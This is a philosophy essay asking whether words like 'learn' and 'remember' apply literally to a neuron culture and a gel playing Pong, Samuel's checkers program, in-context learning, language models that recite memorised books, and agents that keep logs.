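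Figdor's standard reply to behavioural readings is that we should apply them to humans and non-humans alike or not at all. Someone who accepts Machery's suggestion can agree, because it distinguishes two senses of "prefer" without singling out human beings. A pale man may do better in the shade and still like the sun more, so both senses apply to him, while only one applies to the fern. In *Why literalism is still the best game in town* (2020), Figdor nevertheless maintains against Machery and other critics that her interpretation is the best.

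The reviewer of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also notes that two capacities can be closely related without being the same or one being an inferior version of the other. For example, bats and some people can find their way by echoes, but they do it differently.

### Shared equations and shared names

In her book, Figdor relies more on mathematics than on verbs. One of her main examples is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to describe how people choose between two options. In the model, noisy evidence for one option raises a running total and evidence for the other lowers it, until the total reaches an upper or lower limit that determines the choice. When the options are hard to tell apart, the total drifts slowly, so the choice takes longer and is more often wrong. Experimenters found the same relationship in fruit flies trained to pick the stronger of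 two odours. Figdor takes this as strong evidence that flies and people share a capacity for making decisions.

Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, replies with an example from road traffic. Engineers can use equations for the flow of liquids to predict the flow of cars, because density and speed are related in the same way in both, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. A model leaves out most of what it represents, so its success in a new place shows that the two things are alike in some respect, and we need other evidence to find out how alike they are. Drayson thinks some of this evidence suggests that flies and humans make decisions differently. Other models of human decision-making include steps such as formulating a problem and retrieving options from long-term memory, and researchers have not successfully applied those models to flies.

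Figdor regards such models as biased towards humans. But as Drayson points out, psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model for humans too, so its origin can't be the reason it is neutral.

García Rodríguez thinks the argument also begs the question. Figdor holds that it is simpler to suppose that "decide" names one capacity in flies and people than that it names two. García Rodríguez (2020), *Reply to Figdor*, objects that simplicity supports this only if we have already granted that flies make decisions. Figdor had answered that scientists are entitled to assume so, because extending a model to a new species involves making that assumption. García Rodríguez agrees that the scientists have done nothing wrong. But he replies that they weren't trying to find out whether "decide" applies to flies, and a philosopher asking that question can't take their assumption as the answer. This seems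 right. Even if the traffic engineers had routinely called cars a liquid, their success in predicting jams would not have shown that cars are a liquid.

The phrase "free energy" causes a similar problem in the Pong studies. Kagan and colleagues use it for a statistical quantity that measures roughly how badly a system's internal model fits its input. Strong and colleagues observe that ions in a gel also move in ways that minimise free energy, and they cite this as a reason to compare the gel with neurons. But the free energy in their equations is the physical kind, which also falls when sugar dissolves in tea. The mathematics of the two quantities is related, but using the same name for both makes the gel sound more like a brain than the experiment shows it to be.

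In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has begged the question of whether it understands anything. He suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anybody could still be convinced that it understood. Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina's *Apply Rich Psychological Terms in AI with Care* (2019) urged AI researchers to be careful with rich psychological terms such as "theory of mind". Readers bring everything they know about people to such a term, including much that the researchers never tested. "Sentience" had that effect in the neuron study, even though the study defined the word.

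### Whether literalism has to include the gel

Figdor can't exclude the gel just because it isn't alive. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she writes that the restriction of psychological language to biology is empirical and may well be temporary, given advances in artificial intelligence. She also can't say that the scientists never claimed anything psychological. They were careful in what they said about learning, but they put "memory" in the title of a scientific journal article, and her argument starts from that kind of usage. By default, then, we should take the title to mean that the gel has what people have when they remember.

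Figdor's best option is to say that the title is literal but false. According to Drayson, she accepts that if the drift-diffusion model fitted a body of water, this would be some evidence that the water made decisions, but that we would have legitimate scientific reasons to deny that it did. There are similar reasons in the gel's case. A memory foam mattress keeps a sleeper's shape for a few seconds after she gets up, but it doesn't remember her. If the gel retains the ball's movements only in this way, it doesn't remember them either.

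But these reasons come from a view about what remembering involves, and once we have such a view, the scientists' choice of words adds very little to the argument. Drayson could use the same kind of reasons against literal claims about flies and neurons.

Habituation, in which a response weakens as a stimulus is repeated, is a harder case for Figdor because she uses it as an example herself. Babies habituate to a puppet that keeps jumping twice, and certain neurons habituate to familiar sights. Strong told Physics World that each successive stimulation moves the gel's ions "less and less as they gather". We might say that the gel is just filling up, as a sponge does. Psychologists rule out a similar explanation for babies, that they are just tired, by changing the stimulus. When the puppet jumps three times, the babies look longer again. But the gel might pass a crude version of this test.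 If we stimulated a fresh part of it, where few ions had gathered, the ions there would probably move readily again.

To exclude the gel, a literalist would have to add a condition, such as that the baby's response weakens because she recognises what she sees. That may well be true, but it makes the human case the standard again, which Figdor wanted to avoid.

McDermott's advice works better here than a default rule. Without psychological words, we can say that ions in the gel collected where the voltage had been, and a computer moved a paddle to where the ions were. In the dish, cells changed their pattern of firing so that the paddle hit the ball more often, but only when a miss led to irregular stimulation. These descriptions give us little reason to say that the gel learned and some reason to say that the cells did, although the missing control and the fresh start in every session make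 the case for the cells weaker than the paper's title suggests. That case depends on whether the results of earlier attempts changed what the system did next, not on any special power of brain tissue, so an ordinary computer program can qualify as well.

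## A checkers program that improves with play

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers (draughts) program whose earlier games changed how it played later ones. He reported in 1959 that in eight to ten hours of play a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who programmed it. He wanted a computer to behave in a way that we would call learning in a person or an animal, and he thought that matches against human opponents would convince people who doubted that machines can learn. He left the philosophical aspects aside, but a doubter could reply that a machine might behave as if it had learned without having done so. To answer this objection, we need to know what changed inside the program and whether that kind of change is learning.

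### Stored positions and adjusted coefficients

The program chose moves by looking ahead through its own possible moves and the opponent's replies, usually at least three moves deep, and further when pieces were about to be captured. It scored the positions it reached and worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of terms, each measuring one feature of the position, such as control of the centre. A number called a coefficient determined how much each feature counted.

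Samuel's simpler method of improvement was rote learning. The program saved the positions it met in play, together with the scores it had worked out for them by looking ahead. Suppose it had scored a position by looking three moves beyond it. If it looked three moves ahead in a later game and reached that position, it could use the saved score, and so in effect look six moves ahead. It could then save the better score that resulted.

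The memory tape could hold a limited number of positions, so Samuel added what he called a form of forgetting. Each position had an age, which rose by one about every twenty moves and halved whenever the program used the position. The program deleted positions that grew too old. By 1959 the tape held about 53,000 positions. The program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved, because positions there seldom recur. Samuel rated it a "rather better-than-average novice" and estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to improve its middle game much.

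His other method changed the scoring formula. A version of the program called Alpha kept the score it had given to a position and compared it, one move later, with a score based on looking ahead from the new position. The later score was usually more reliable because it took in more of the game. If it was higher than the earlier one, the features that had counted in Alpha's favour had probably deserved more weight. Alpha kept a running record of how well each feature had predicted these differences and set the weights accordingly. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and when a feature repeatedly ranked last, Alpha moved it to the end of the reserve list and replaced it with the next one.

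Alpha practised against Beta, a copy that kept its formula fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest coefficient to zero to get it out of what was probably a dead end. The search was unsteady at first, and at least 20 different features had the largest coefficient at some point in an early series of 28 games. The method eventually produced a good middle game but weak openings, the reverse of what rote learning had achieved.

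### One training step

Today's neural networks also improve by adjusting numbers, usually by a simpler rule than Samuel's. For example, a network with a single connection might multiply its input by its weight. If the input is 2 and the weight is 0.5, the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the correct output, called the target, is 3, the output is 2 too low and the squared error is 4.

The training program changes the weight by the step size times the error times the input. With a step size of 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, so the new weight is 0.9. For the same input, the network now outputs 1.8, which is 1.2 too low, and the squared error has fallen to 1.44. If the training program repeats the step many times, the weight approaches 1.5, which gives the correct output of 3.

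The rule works because multiplying the error by the input gives the direction in which to change the weight to reduce the squared error, and how steeply the squared error falls. In a network with billions of weights, the training program calculates such a slope for each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly at once.

One step on one example can also improve the network's answers for other inputs. Suppose the correct output is always one and a half times the input. For an input of 4, the network would have answered 2 before the step and would answer 3.6 after it. This is closer to the correct answer, 6, even though the network never trained on an input of 4. The checkers program benefits from a stored position only when that exact position comes up again, but a better coefficient also helps it in positions it has never seen.

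### What counts as learning

Kodelja (2019), in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*, points out that Samuel's 1959 paper does not contain the definition many textbooks credit to him, that machine learning is the field that enables computers to learn without being explicitly programmed. Barron, Hebets and colleagues (2015), in *Embracing multiple definitions of learning*, collected dozens of definitions of learning from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science.

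The psychologist Jan De Houwer and his colleagues define learning as a change in how a system responds to something, caused by regularities in its environment. Johansson (2024) explains in *Machine Psychology* that a regularity is any pattern that goes beyond a single event, and that saying a system has learned is a claim about what caused the change. We could check this for Alpha by giving the same position to Alpha and to a copy that had played no games. If they chose different moves, the games must have caused the difference.

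Those games can be considered part of Alpha's environment, even though Alpha and Beta were parts of one program on one computer, because Alpha did not control Beta's moves. Alpha also played against people. Similarly, a person can improve at chess by practising against herself.

This definition has the advantage of applying to a system however it works inside, but it seems to include too much. A stiff leather boot bends more easily after a month of daily walks, so its response to the foot has changed because of a regularity in its environment, and nobody thinks the boot has learned anything. The definition also excludes some learning, since a person can learn a fact that she never has occasion to use. If the program saves a position that never comes up again, the position never affects a move, so by this standard the program has learned nothing from it.

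Barron and colleagues avoid the second difficulty. They suggest that most definitions of learning share the idea of an orderly updating of a system based on new information. On this view, behaviour is only evidence of learning. They say explicitly that machines can learn in this sense, and that such learning implies no particular mental states. Samuel's program meets the definition in two ways, because it updated both its store of positions and its coefficients. But the definition also covers a spreadsheet that recalculates a total when a new figure is entered.

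Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, try to combine the two approaches in a single definition. A system learns if processing information from its environment changes its properties in a way that alters both what it *could* do and how it reacts to that same information. In their example, someone who has learned from reading that Paris is the capital of France will react differently when she reads it again. This definition excludes the boot, unless we count pressure from a foot as information. It again includes the unused position, because it changes what the program would do if the position arose.

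Rote learning in checkers fits this definition almost perfectly. The first time a position comes up, the program calculates a score. When the position comes up again, the program looks up the score and uses the saved time to search further. But the navigation program also fits. It marks the road as blocked when the notice about the bridge first arrives and changes nothing if the same notice arrives again.

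A machine can therefore pass these tests easily, but De Houwer's test apparently does not use "learn" in its existing sense. In *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, he told the Association for Psychological Science that most people think of learning as a mechanism for storing information, and he offered his definition as an alternative that makes different systems easier to compare. His sense of the word is technical, though useful. Lövdén and colleagues, by contrast, want their definition to agree with the everyday concept, so passing their test is better evidence that the program literally learned.

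### Hamlyn's demand for knowledge

The philosopher D. W. Hamlyn set a higher standard for learning. As Kodelja reports, he held that learning must involve acquiring knowledge through experience, and that any resulting change in behaviour must come from that knowledge. He concluded that conditioning, as when a rat comes to press a lever for water, is not learning. He thought that even rote learning requires a person to understand what is going on.

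Kodelja replies that hardly anyone denies that animals learn, and that machine learning is learning too, though so far only at the level of animals and the lower forms of human learning. He adds that if Samuel's rote method is as real as human rote learning, more advanced methods must be real learning too. The argument about animals is better, because someone who agrees with Hamlyn would not accept that the program's rote learning is like a person's. A child who memorises the seven times table knows that she is reciting facts about numbers, and nothing in the checkers program corresponds to that.

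But the animal cases show that "learn" already has a less demanding sense. Johansson describes a thirsty rat that gets water for turning around when techno plays and for pressing a lever when classical music plays. After a while it does each at the right time. We say that the rat has learned to do this, and we mean it literally, whether or not it knows any facts about music.

In this sense, Samuel's program literally learned to play better checkers. It acquired an ability it had lacked, it did so because of how its earlier attempts had turned out, and it could use the ability in new positions. The gel that played Pong does not meet the second condition, because a miss did not make the gel less likely to repeat the mistake.

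Learning requires that some results count as better than others for the system, but the system doesn't have to decide which. Samuel fixed the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good, and he noted that if he reversed it, the program would get better and better at giving its pieces away. One might object that the program therefore had no goal of its own, but the rat didn't choose to be thirsty either. The experimenter withheld water, and evolution made water matter to rats.

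Whether the program learned any facts is a separate question, because learning a fact involves coming to believe it. The program plays as if control of the centre were worth a certain amount, but that value affects only the score, and the score affects only the choice of move. Even if that were enough for a belief, the program could not have learned that a king is worth more than an ordinary piece, because Samuel had set their values at three to two from the start.

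### Bringsjord's demand for proof

Some philosophers and computer scientists deny that any of this is real learning. Kodelja quotes three conditions that Selmer Bringsjord and three colleagues set in 2018 for learning a mathematical function, a rule that assigns a number to every whole number. The learner must understand the function's formal definition and be able to produce its value for every whole number and prove those values correct.

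One function adds up all the whole numbers from 1 to a given number. A good pupil can explain what it is, work out that its value for 10 is 55, and prove that multiplying the given number by the next whole number and halving the result always gives the right answer. A small network trained on examples might also answer 55, but it might be slightly wrong for numbers much larger than those in its training, and it could not prove anything. Bringsjord and his colleagues concluded that no existing form of machine learning was real learning.

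In 2018 that was correct by their standard. But in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how much time computers need to solve a certain logic problem. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. A system that can do this can also prove that a schoolbook function has the values it should, so it satisfies the demand for proof in many cases. With enough time and memory, it can calculate the values as well as any pupil.

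The remaining condition is that the learner must understand the definition. Bringsjord and his colleagues wanted to measure understanding by tests, so that their argument would not depend on what understanding is. If a model can restate a definition, apply it to unfamiliar cases and prove theorems from it, it is hard to see which test it would fail. They could return to Searle's view that following rules is never enough for understanding, but then their argument would no longer be about learning.

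Training a network on examples of a function produces weights but doesn't certify that they are correct, and a proof produced by the trained network is not a proof about its training. Skeptics could also raise this point, and it is a good reason to check a network's answers before relying on them. But it doesn't show that the network cannot learn a function the way pupils do, since pupils also learn functions by being told the definition and working from it.

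The greater problem with the three conditions is that they exclude far too much. The trade magazine Information Age introduced the argument by remarking that people, dogs and even toads learn, but toads cannot meet the conditions because they cannot prove theorems. Kodelja says that Bringsjord and his colleagues accept that conditioning and several other kinds of learning studied by psychologists are not real learning either. Their conditions describe mastery of a piece of mathematics, which is only one of the things people learn. Someone who has learned to swim, or learned her neighbour's name, has met none of them.

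### Learning that engineers run

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, raise a different objection. A toddler with a new toy may poke at it, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or stop and imagine what else the toy could do. She switches between these ways of learning by herself. For an AI model, engineers collect and clean the data, decide what counts as an error or a reward, and arrange the stages of training by trial and error. Dupoux and colleagues say that learning is *outsourced* to human experts. They add that a model learns "essentially nothing" after a company deploys it. If the world changes, the experts have to adapt the model or build a new one.

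They propose a design in which one part learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a third decides when to use each. The proposal shows that they think the missing ability is learning autonomously, as children do. Their title makes a broader claim, but a system can learn without learning autonomously. A pupil whose teacher picks every exercise and marks every answer still learns arithmetic. A system can also have learned even if it no longer learns. Someone who loses the ability to form new memories at fifty can still speak the French she learned at school.

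Samuel's program was autonomous in some respects but not in others. Samuel supplied the list of features because he found no satisfactory way to have the program produce its own, as he would have liked. He could also intervene by hand when the learning went wrong. But the program generated its own practice games, and Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, even when it played people. It therefore kept learning while in use, an ability Dupoux and colleagues find missing from current models.

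Some more recent programs do so too. An email filter may adjust its scores whenever its owner marks a message as junk. Johansson tested OpenNARS for Applications, a program that forms and revises hypotheses while it runs, on tasks like those psychologists give to animals. In one, the program had to choose between two stimuli and received feedback on its choices. When Johansson reversed the correct choice halfway through, the program changed its behaviour to match. These tasks were very simple, but the results show that a machine can continue to learn after its use begins. The claim that deployed systems learn nothing is about right for a typical language model, whose weights stay fixed until its developer trains it again.

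A more serious worry behind the word "outsourced" is that a language model does not contain the software that trains it, whereas Samuel's program contained the instructions that changed its coefficients. Perhaps, then, the engineers shape the model as a potter shapes clay, and it is no more a learner than a pot is. But unlike a potter, who knows what shape she wants, the engineers don't know which weights they want and could not have written them down. The weights depend on the training examples and on the errors the model makes, just as the change of 0.4 in the worked example depended on the network answering 1 instead of 3. It would be more exact to say that the model and its training software together form a system that learns. "The model learned French" is then a natural way to report the result, because the model is the part that keeps the ability.

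### Improvement that lasts as long as the prompt

A language model can also get better at a task while its weights stay the same. Computer scientists call this in-context learning. Suppose a user types that 3 becomes 7, 5 becomes 11 and 10 becomes 21, and asks what 20 becomes. A capable model follows the pattern in the examples, doubling the number and adding one, and answers 41. In a new conversation without the examples, it has no way to determine what 20 should become.

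Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the examples have the same effect on the output as a small change in the weights. Inside the model, one layer gathers information from the prompt and passes on a list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer multiplies by its weights. Let *a* be the activation without the examples, and let *d* be the shift that the examples cause, so that with them the activation is *a* + *d*. If *W* is the table, or matrix, of weights in the next layer, then leaving out the examples and adding the following matrix to *W* gives exactly the same result:

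*W d a*ᵀ / |*a*|²

Here *a*ᵀ is the activation written as a row, and |*a*|² is the sum of the squares of its numbers. The formula is easiest to check with single numbers. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the activation is 2 and the shift is 1. With the examples, the layer calculates 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5. The formula changes the weight by 0.5 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 0.25, and the new weight of 0.75 times the old activation of 2 is also 1.5. When *W* is a matrix, many changes would produce the right output, and the formula gives the smallest.

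Dherin and colleagues stress that the model only behaves as it would if somebody had changed its weights, and that the computer never calculates this change, so the model is not training itself as it reads. The required change also differs from one piece of the text to another, so there is no single set of new weights that the model has in effect acquired.

The equivalence also holds for every prompt, including nonsense, and for an untrained network with random weights, so it can't by itself show that a model is learning. Dherin and colleagues found a closer link in a simplified model with specially chosen weights, where reading a set of examples has exactly the same effect as one training step that reduces the squared error on them. This proves that such a network can carry out something like training as it reads, but leaves open whether a particular language model does so.

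The definitions differ on whether improvement that disappears when the prompt is removed counts as learning. Several that Barron and colleagues collected require a lasting or relatively permanent change, which would exclude it. Others require only that experience changes behaviour, and one specifies that the change is reversible. In everyday usage, learning generally doesn't have to last long. A guest who picks up a card game at a party and has forgotten it a week later still learned the game.

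But the guest can still play after her host stops explaining, whereas the model needs the examples to stay in its input. In this respect it is more like a clerk who can fill in forms only by following a sheet of examples. We wouldn't normally say that such a clerk had learned the job.

Which comparison is better depends on what we take the learner to be. If it is the trained network, it has not learned the rule, because nothing in it has changed. A chatbot, however, consists of a network and a running record of the conversation. It can apply the rule to a new number half an hour and several unrelated questions after the user typed the examples. This seems enough to say that the chatbot literally learned the rule, and that it lost it when the conversation ended. One could object that the record is no more a part of the chatbot than the sheet is a part of the clerk. But the clerk could have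 kept the examples in her own memory, while a chatbot with fixed weights can keep them only in the record.

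## A language model that recites a book

A chatbot that picks up a rule from examples loses it when the conversation ends, but its weights keep what training has put into them, which sometimes includes a whole book. In 2025 researchers gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", and it then produced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Computer scientists say that the model has memorised the book. But people remember facts and events as well as words, and a model might remember one of these without remembering the others.

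### Measuring what a model has memorised

Researchers usually test whether a model has memorised a passage by giving it the beginning and measuring the probability it assigns to the exact continuation. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gave each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%, it would produce all 50 with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Most continuations are far less probable, because a text can sensibly continue in many ways.

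Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used this method on 200 books and 14 models with publicly available weights. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book, calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50, then moved ten characters forward and repeated the test. *The Great Gatsby* alone required about 27,000 tests. They counted a continuation as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, which means the model would produce it at least once in a thousand attempts on average.

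Most of the models had memorised very little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. Continuations that it would reproduce with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of *Harry Potter*, compared with 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a Richard Kadrey novel in the same training data. In a random sample from the whole collection of books, the model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages, an average that hides these differences between books.

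Cooper and colleagues also tested the Llama models on four books published after training had ended, which the models could not have memorised. The only continuations that passed the threshold were copyright notices and popular quotations. For one of these books, every other continuation had a probability below one in a million billion. They ran the same test on Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. It passed only on famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, which were probably in its training data from other sources.

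To reproduce the whole of *Harry Potter*, the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B search for the most probable continuation, 50 tokens at a time. The model was soon continuing only from its own earlier output. The researchers helped only by inserting the next chapter heading whenever the model output an end-of-text signal. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model occasionally left out a one-line paragraph.

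Commercial chatbots can do this too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. Two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, complied with a plain request to continue the book and reproduced 77% and 70% of it, respectively. Most attempts with other books yielded 10% or less.

A model can produce a text that it hasn't memorised. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can give the answer to a sum it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) replies that extraction is good evidence of memorisation if researchers compare the text with similar text from outside the training data. A chatbot asked to repeat a paragraph that we supply does equally well whether or not the paragraph was in its training data,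 so its success isn't evidence of memory. Short continuations are also easy to guess. The model OLMo 2 32B correctly continued 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data for ten tokens, but about 1.8% of passages from later articles would pass the same test. About a quarter of its apparent memorisation could therefore have been guesswork. With continuations of 50 tokens, guesswork almost disappeared.

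The same comparison revealed text that a model has stored but can hardly ever produce. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author to find out how high a probability Llama 3.1 70B could give to a continuation it had not seen. The highest, rounded up, was 10⁻²¹. Continuations more probable than that covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, which is evidence that the model had memorised them. But at a thousand attempts a second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to be reasonably sure of producing a continuation with a probability of 10⁻²¹. The researchers could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The rest of the memorised text is a little like a list of words that someone has forgotten but can still relearn easily.

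### How much a weight can hold

Morris and colleagues estimated the maximum amount that a model can memorise. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns that would help a model predict them. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from a list of 2,048. Specifying one token from that list takes 11 bits, so specifying a string takes 704. If a trained model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, specifying that token takes only one bit, ten fewer than without the model. They counted the bits saved in this way as the bits memorised.

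As a model was trained on more strings, the total it memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not go towards memorising.

At that rate, a model with a billion weights could memorise 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. At one byte per character, that is enough for about 1,660 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, and more if the model compresses them. But a developer who wanted a useful model would not use its capacity to store books. Morris and colleagues found that when a model's training set contained more ordinary text than it could memorise, the model came to rely on general patterns and kept less of the individual passages.

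The figure also depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for another family of models that memorised random labels, or 98 megabytes for a billion weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, or 250 megabytes. On any of these estimates, a model can keep only a small part of what it trains on. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of the size of that text.

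"Memorise" has a technical sense in this research. If training slightly raises the probability that a model assigns to a sonnet, the model has memorised a few bits of it, but we wouldn't say that a person had memorised a sonnet because it sounded faintly familiar. Engineers define "memory" broadly too. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a lasting state that a system writes during training or use and can later address, and that steadily influences its output. A model can have memory in this sense without remembering anything as people do.

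### Storing a text and knowing it by heart

Llama 3.1 70B literally stores *Harry Potter*. After the first few words, only its weights could have supplied the text it produced. Samuel's checkers program kept each position as a separate record, whereas the model holds the book in the same weights as everything else it has learned. But storing requires very little, since a notebook also stores sentences.

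Knowing a poem by heart doesn't fit neatly into any of the three main kinds of memory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) describes. Someone may remember speaking at a conference in Budapest (episodic), that Budapest is the capital of Hungary (semantic), and how to ride a bicycle (procedural). A person who knows a poem by heart can recall its words as she would a fact, but she has also learned through practice to produce them in order, which is more like a skill.

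To know a text by heart, a person only needs to have learned to produce the words and to have kept that ability. She doesn't have to remember any of the afternoons she spent practising, or even understand the words. A choir may know a Latin mass by heart without knowing any Latin.

Llama 3.1 70B meets both conditions for *Harry Potter*. The training software adjusted the model's weights because the model predicted the next words badly, and the model can now produce the book from a short cue or carry on from a passage in the middle. A search program with the book on its disk can also find a passage and print what follows, but nobody would say that it knows the book by heart. The difference is that somebody gave that program the text, while the model had to acquire its ability through failed attempts, as Samuel's program did when it adjusted its coefficients.

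"The model knows *Harry Potter* by heart" is therefore literally true. An actor can know her part and still say "the" instead of "a", so a few slips don't count against the model, and tests that require an exact match can underestimate what it knows. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) found that allowing small differences raised the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. But Llama 3.1 70B does not know most of *The Da Vinci Code* by heart, although it has stored most of it, just as a person who needed 100,000 attempts to get a line right would not know the line.

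On one traditional theory, remembering a fact means having known it continuously since learning it, and knowing normally involves believing. Some philosophers think people can remember things they don't believe, but such cases are unusual. A model can retain the information that Budapest is the capital of Hungary, but whether it remembers this fact as people do depends on whether it believes anything. Its recitations are poor evidence that it does, since a person can also recite *Harry Potter* without believing there is a school for wizards.

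### Remembering an event

The most influential theory of remembering events is the causal theory, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out in 1966. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory?*, summarise it in three conditions. To remember an event, a person must represent it now, she must have experienced it when it happened, and that experience must have caused the present representation through a memory trace, a lasting internal state that carries information about the event.

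They explain the last condition with the story of Roger, who goes to a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. If he then makes up a story that happens to match the show in every detail, he isn't remembering the show, because it did not cause his story. Suppose instead that he described the show to his friend Lane before the accident, and Lane now describes it back to him. The show is then a cause of what Roger thinks, but he has relearned about it from Lane. To remember it, he would need a trace of his own, though he could still need a great deal of prompting, as long as the prompts helped the trace and did not replace it.

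The experiments with books draw much the same distinction. A chatbot that repeats a paragraph we have just given it is like Roger after Lane's visit. A model that continues *Harry Potter* from a few words also needs a prompt, but it must supply the rest itself. In *Memory*, Deutscher (2017) reports the view that we remember something only to the extent that we retain a structural analogue of it, and otherwise imagine or infer it. The comparison with unseen text similarly separates what a model has retained from what it can guess.

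Martin and Deutscher thought of each memory trace as a distinct state with its own content. A language model's weights may not fit that description, because every text in the training data may change the same weights. But many philosophers now think that human memories overlap in a similar way, with each experience adjusting connections shaped by earlier ones, so if overlap rules out traces in the model, it also rules them out in people.

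The condition that the rememberer experienced the event is harder to meet. In training, the model predicts the next tokens of many passages at once. Morris and colleagues processed 2,048 sequences at a time, so each adjustment of the weights combined the errors on all of them. Training is an experience if anything that leaves a lasting change in a system is one, but by that standard a bridge that sags after forty years of traffic has experienced the traffic. Martin and Deutscher require the subject to have represented the event at the time. The model may well represent something about the words as it predicts them, but predicting them does not require it to represent that it is processing them on a particular occasion.

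We can judge the recitation without settling whether training is an experience, because the model produces the words of the book, not an account of how it came across them. A chatbot may say that it read *Harry Potter* during training, but it can infer this from what it has learned about language models. People also know some events in their own lives only second-hand. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone remembers that he visited the CN Tower as a child, but only because his parents later told him. His memory is semantic, even though it concerns his own past.

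Kourken Michaelian has since argued that remembering an event doesn't require a trace of it. Psychologists have found that people partly construct their memories as they recall them, using details from other experiences, and people may construct a memory in the same way even when no detail comes from the event itself. According to his simulation theory, remembering is constructing an episode from one's past by a reliable process. Roger's lucky story still doesn't count as remembering, because people who make things up rarely get them right. But after Lane's visit, he might count as remembering the show, if his memory now works properly.

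Simulationism treats remembering as construction, and language models construct every sentence they produce. In *Naturalism and Simulationism in the Philosophy of Memory*, Andonovski and Michaelian attribute the construction involved in remembering to a specialised neurocognitive system. Taken strictly, that would exclude computers, although the argument from construction doesn't depend on neurons. The greater difficulty is that the episode has to belong to the rememberer's own past, and the recited book is about somebody else. If the model described itself reading the book, it would also need a reliable way of constructing such scenes, and learning to predict novels doesn't provide one. A model that recites a book therefore doesn't recall an episode on either theory.

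### Agents that keep a log

Some language models now work as agents that carry out multi-step tasks and log what they did. Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong file on Tuesday and restores it from a backup. On Thursday it reads Tuesday's log and checks the file name before deleting anything. Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that agents need episodic memory because it lets an organism learn about a particular situation from a single occurrence. The log gives this agent something similar to episodic memory.

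The philosopher Christoph Hoerl considers a person who can think about a past event only because she has read about it in her diary. If another person remembers the event, something other than a diary entry must make this possible. The agent's log is less clearly outside the agent than a diary is outside its reader, so the agent may not be in the reader's position. A chatbot can learn a rule from a conversation only if we count the record of the conversation as part of the chatbot. If we treat the agent in the same way, its log can be an internal trace.

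If the log contains only "deleted the wrong file, restored it", the agent learns from it what any other reader would, just as Roger learns from Lane. A complete record of the session preserves the information the agent received, in the order it arrived. When the same model processes this record again, it can recreate much of its internal activity from Tuesday, though an exact copy of the model could too. Someone could insert an event that never happened, and the agent might accept it. But people also absorb false details into their memories, so this doesn't show that the agent never remembers.

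Endel Tulving, who introduced the term "episodic memory", would also have looked for a subjective awareness of remembering. *Memory GAPS* (2024), which applies his framework to language models, notes that he considered this awareness one of the most compelling features of episodic memory. Some philosophers regard it as essential. The patient RB could retrieve information from his past experiences but had no sense that the memories were his own. Stanley Klein denies that RB was genuinely remembering, but the causal theory implies that he was.

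If Klein is right, an agent would have to be conscious to recall deleting the file. On the causal theory, an agent with complete records comes much closer to recalling episodes than a model that recites a book does, because the agent represents something it did and has a trace of that event. It has at least what researchers who study animals call episodic-like memory, which is information about what happened, where and when. But the causal theory also requires the agent to have experienced Tuesday's session, and we can't establish that from a log. For now, "the agent recalls deleting the file" is literally true only if we understand "experience" broadly.

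### Whether a model contains its training works

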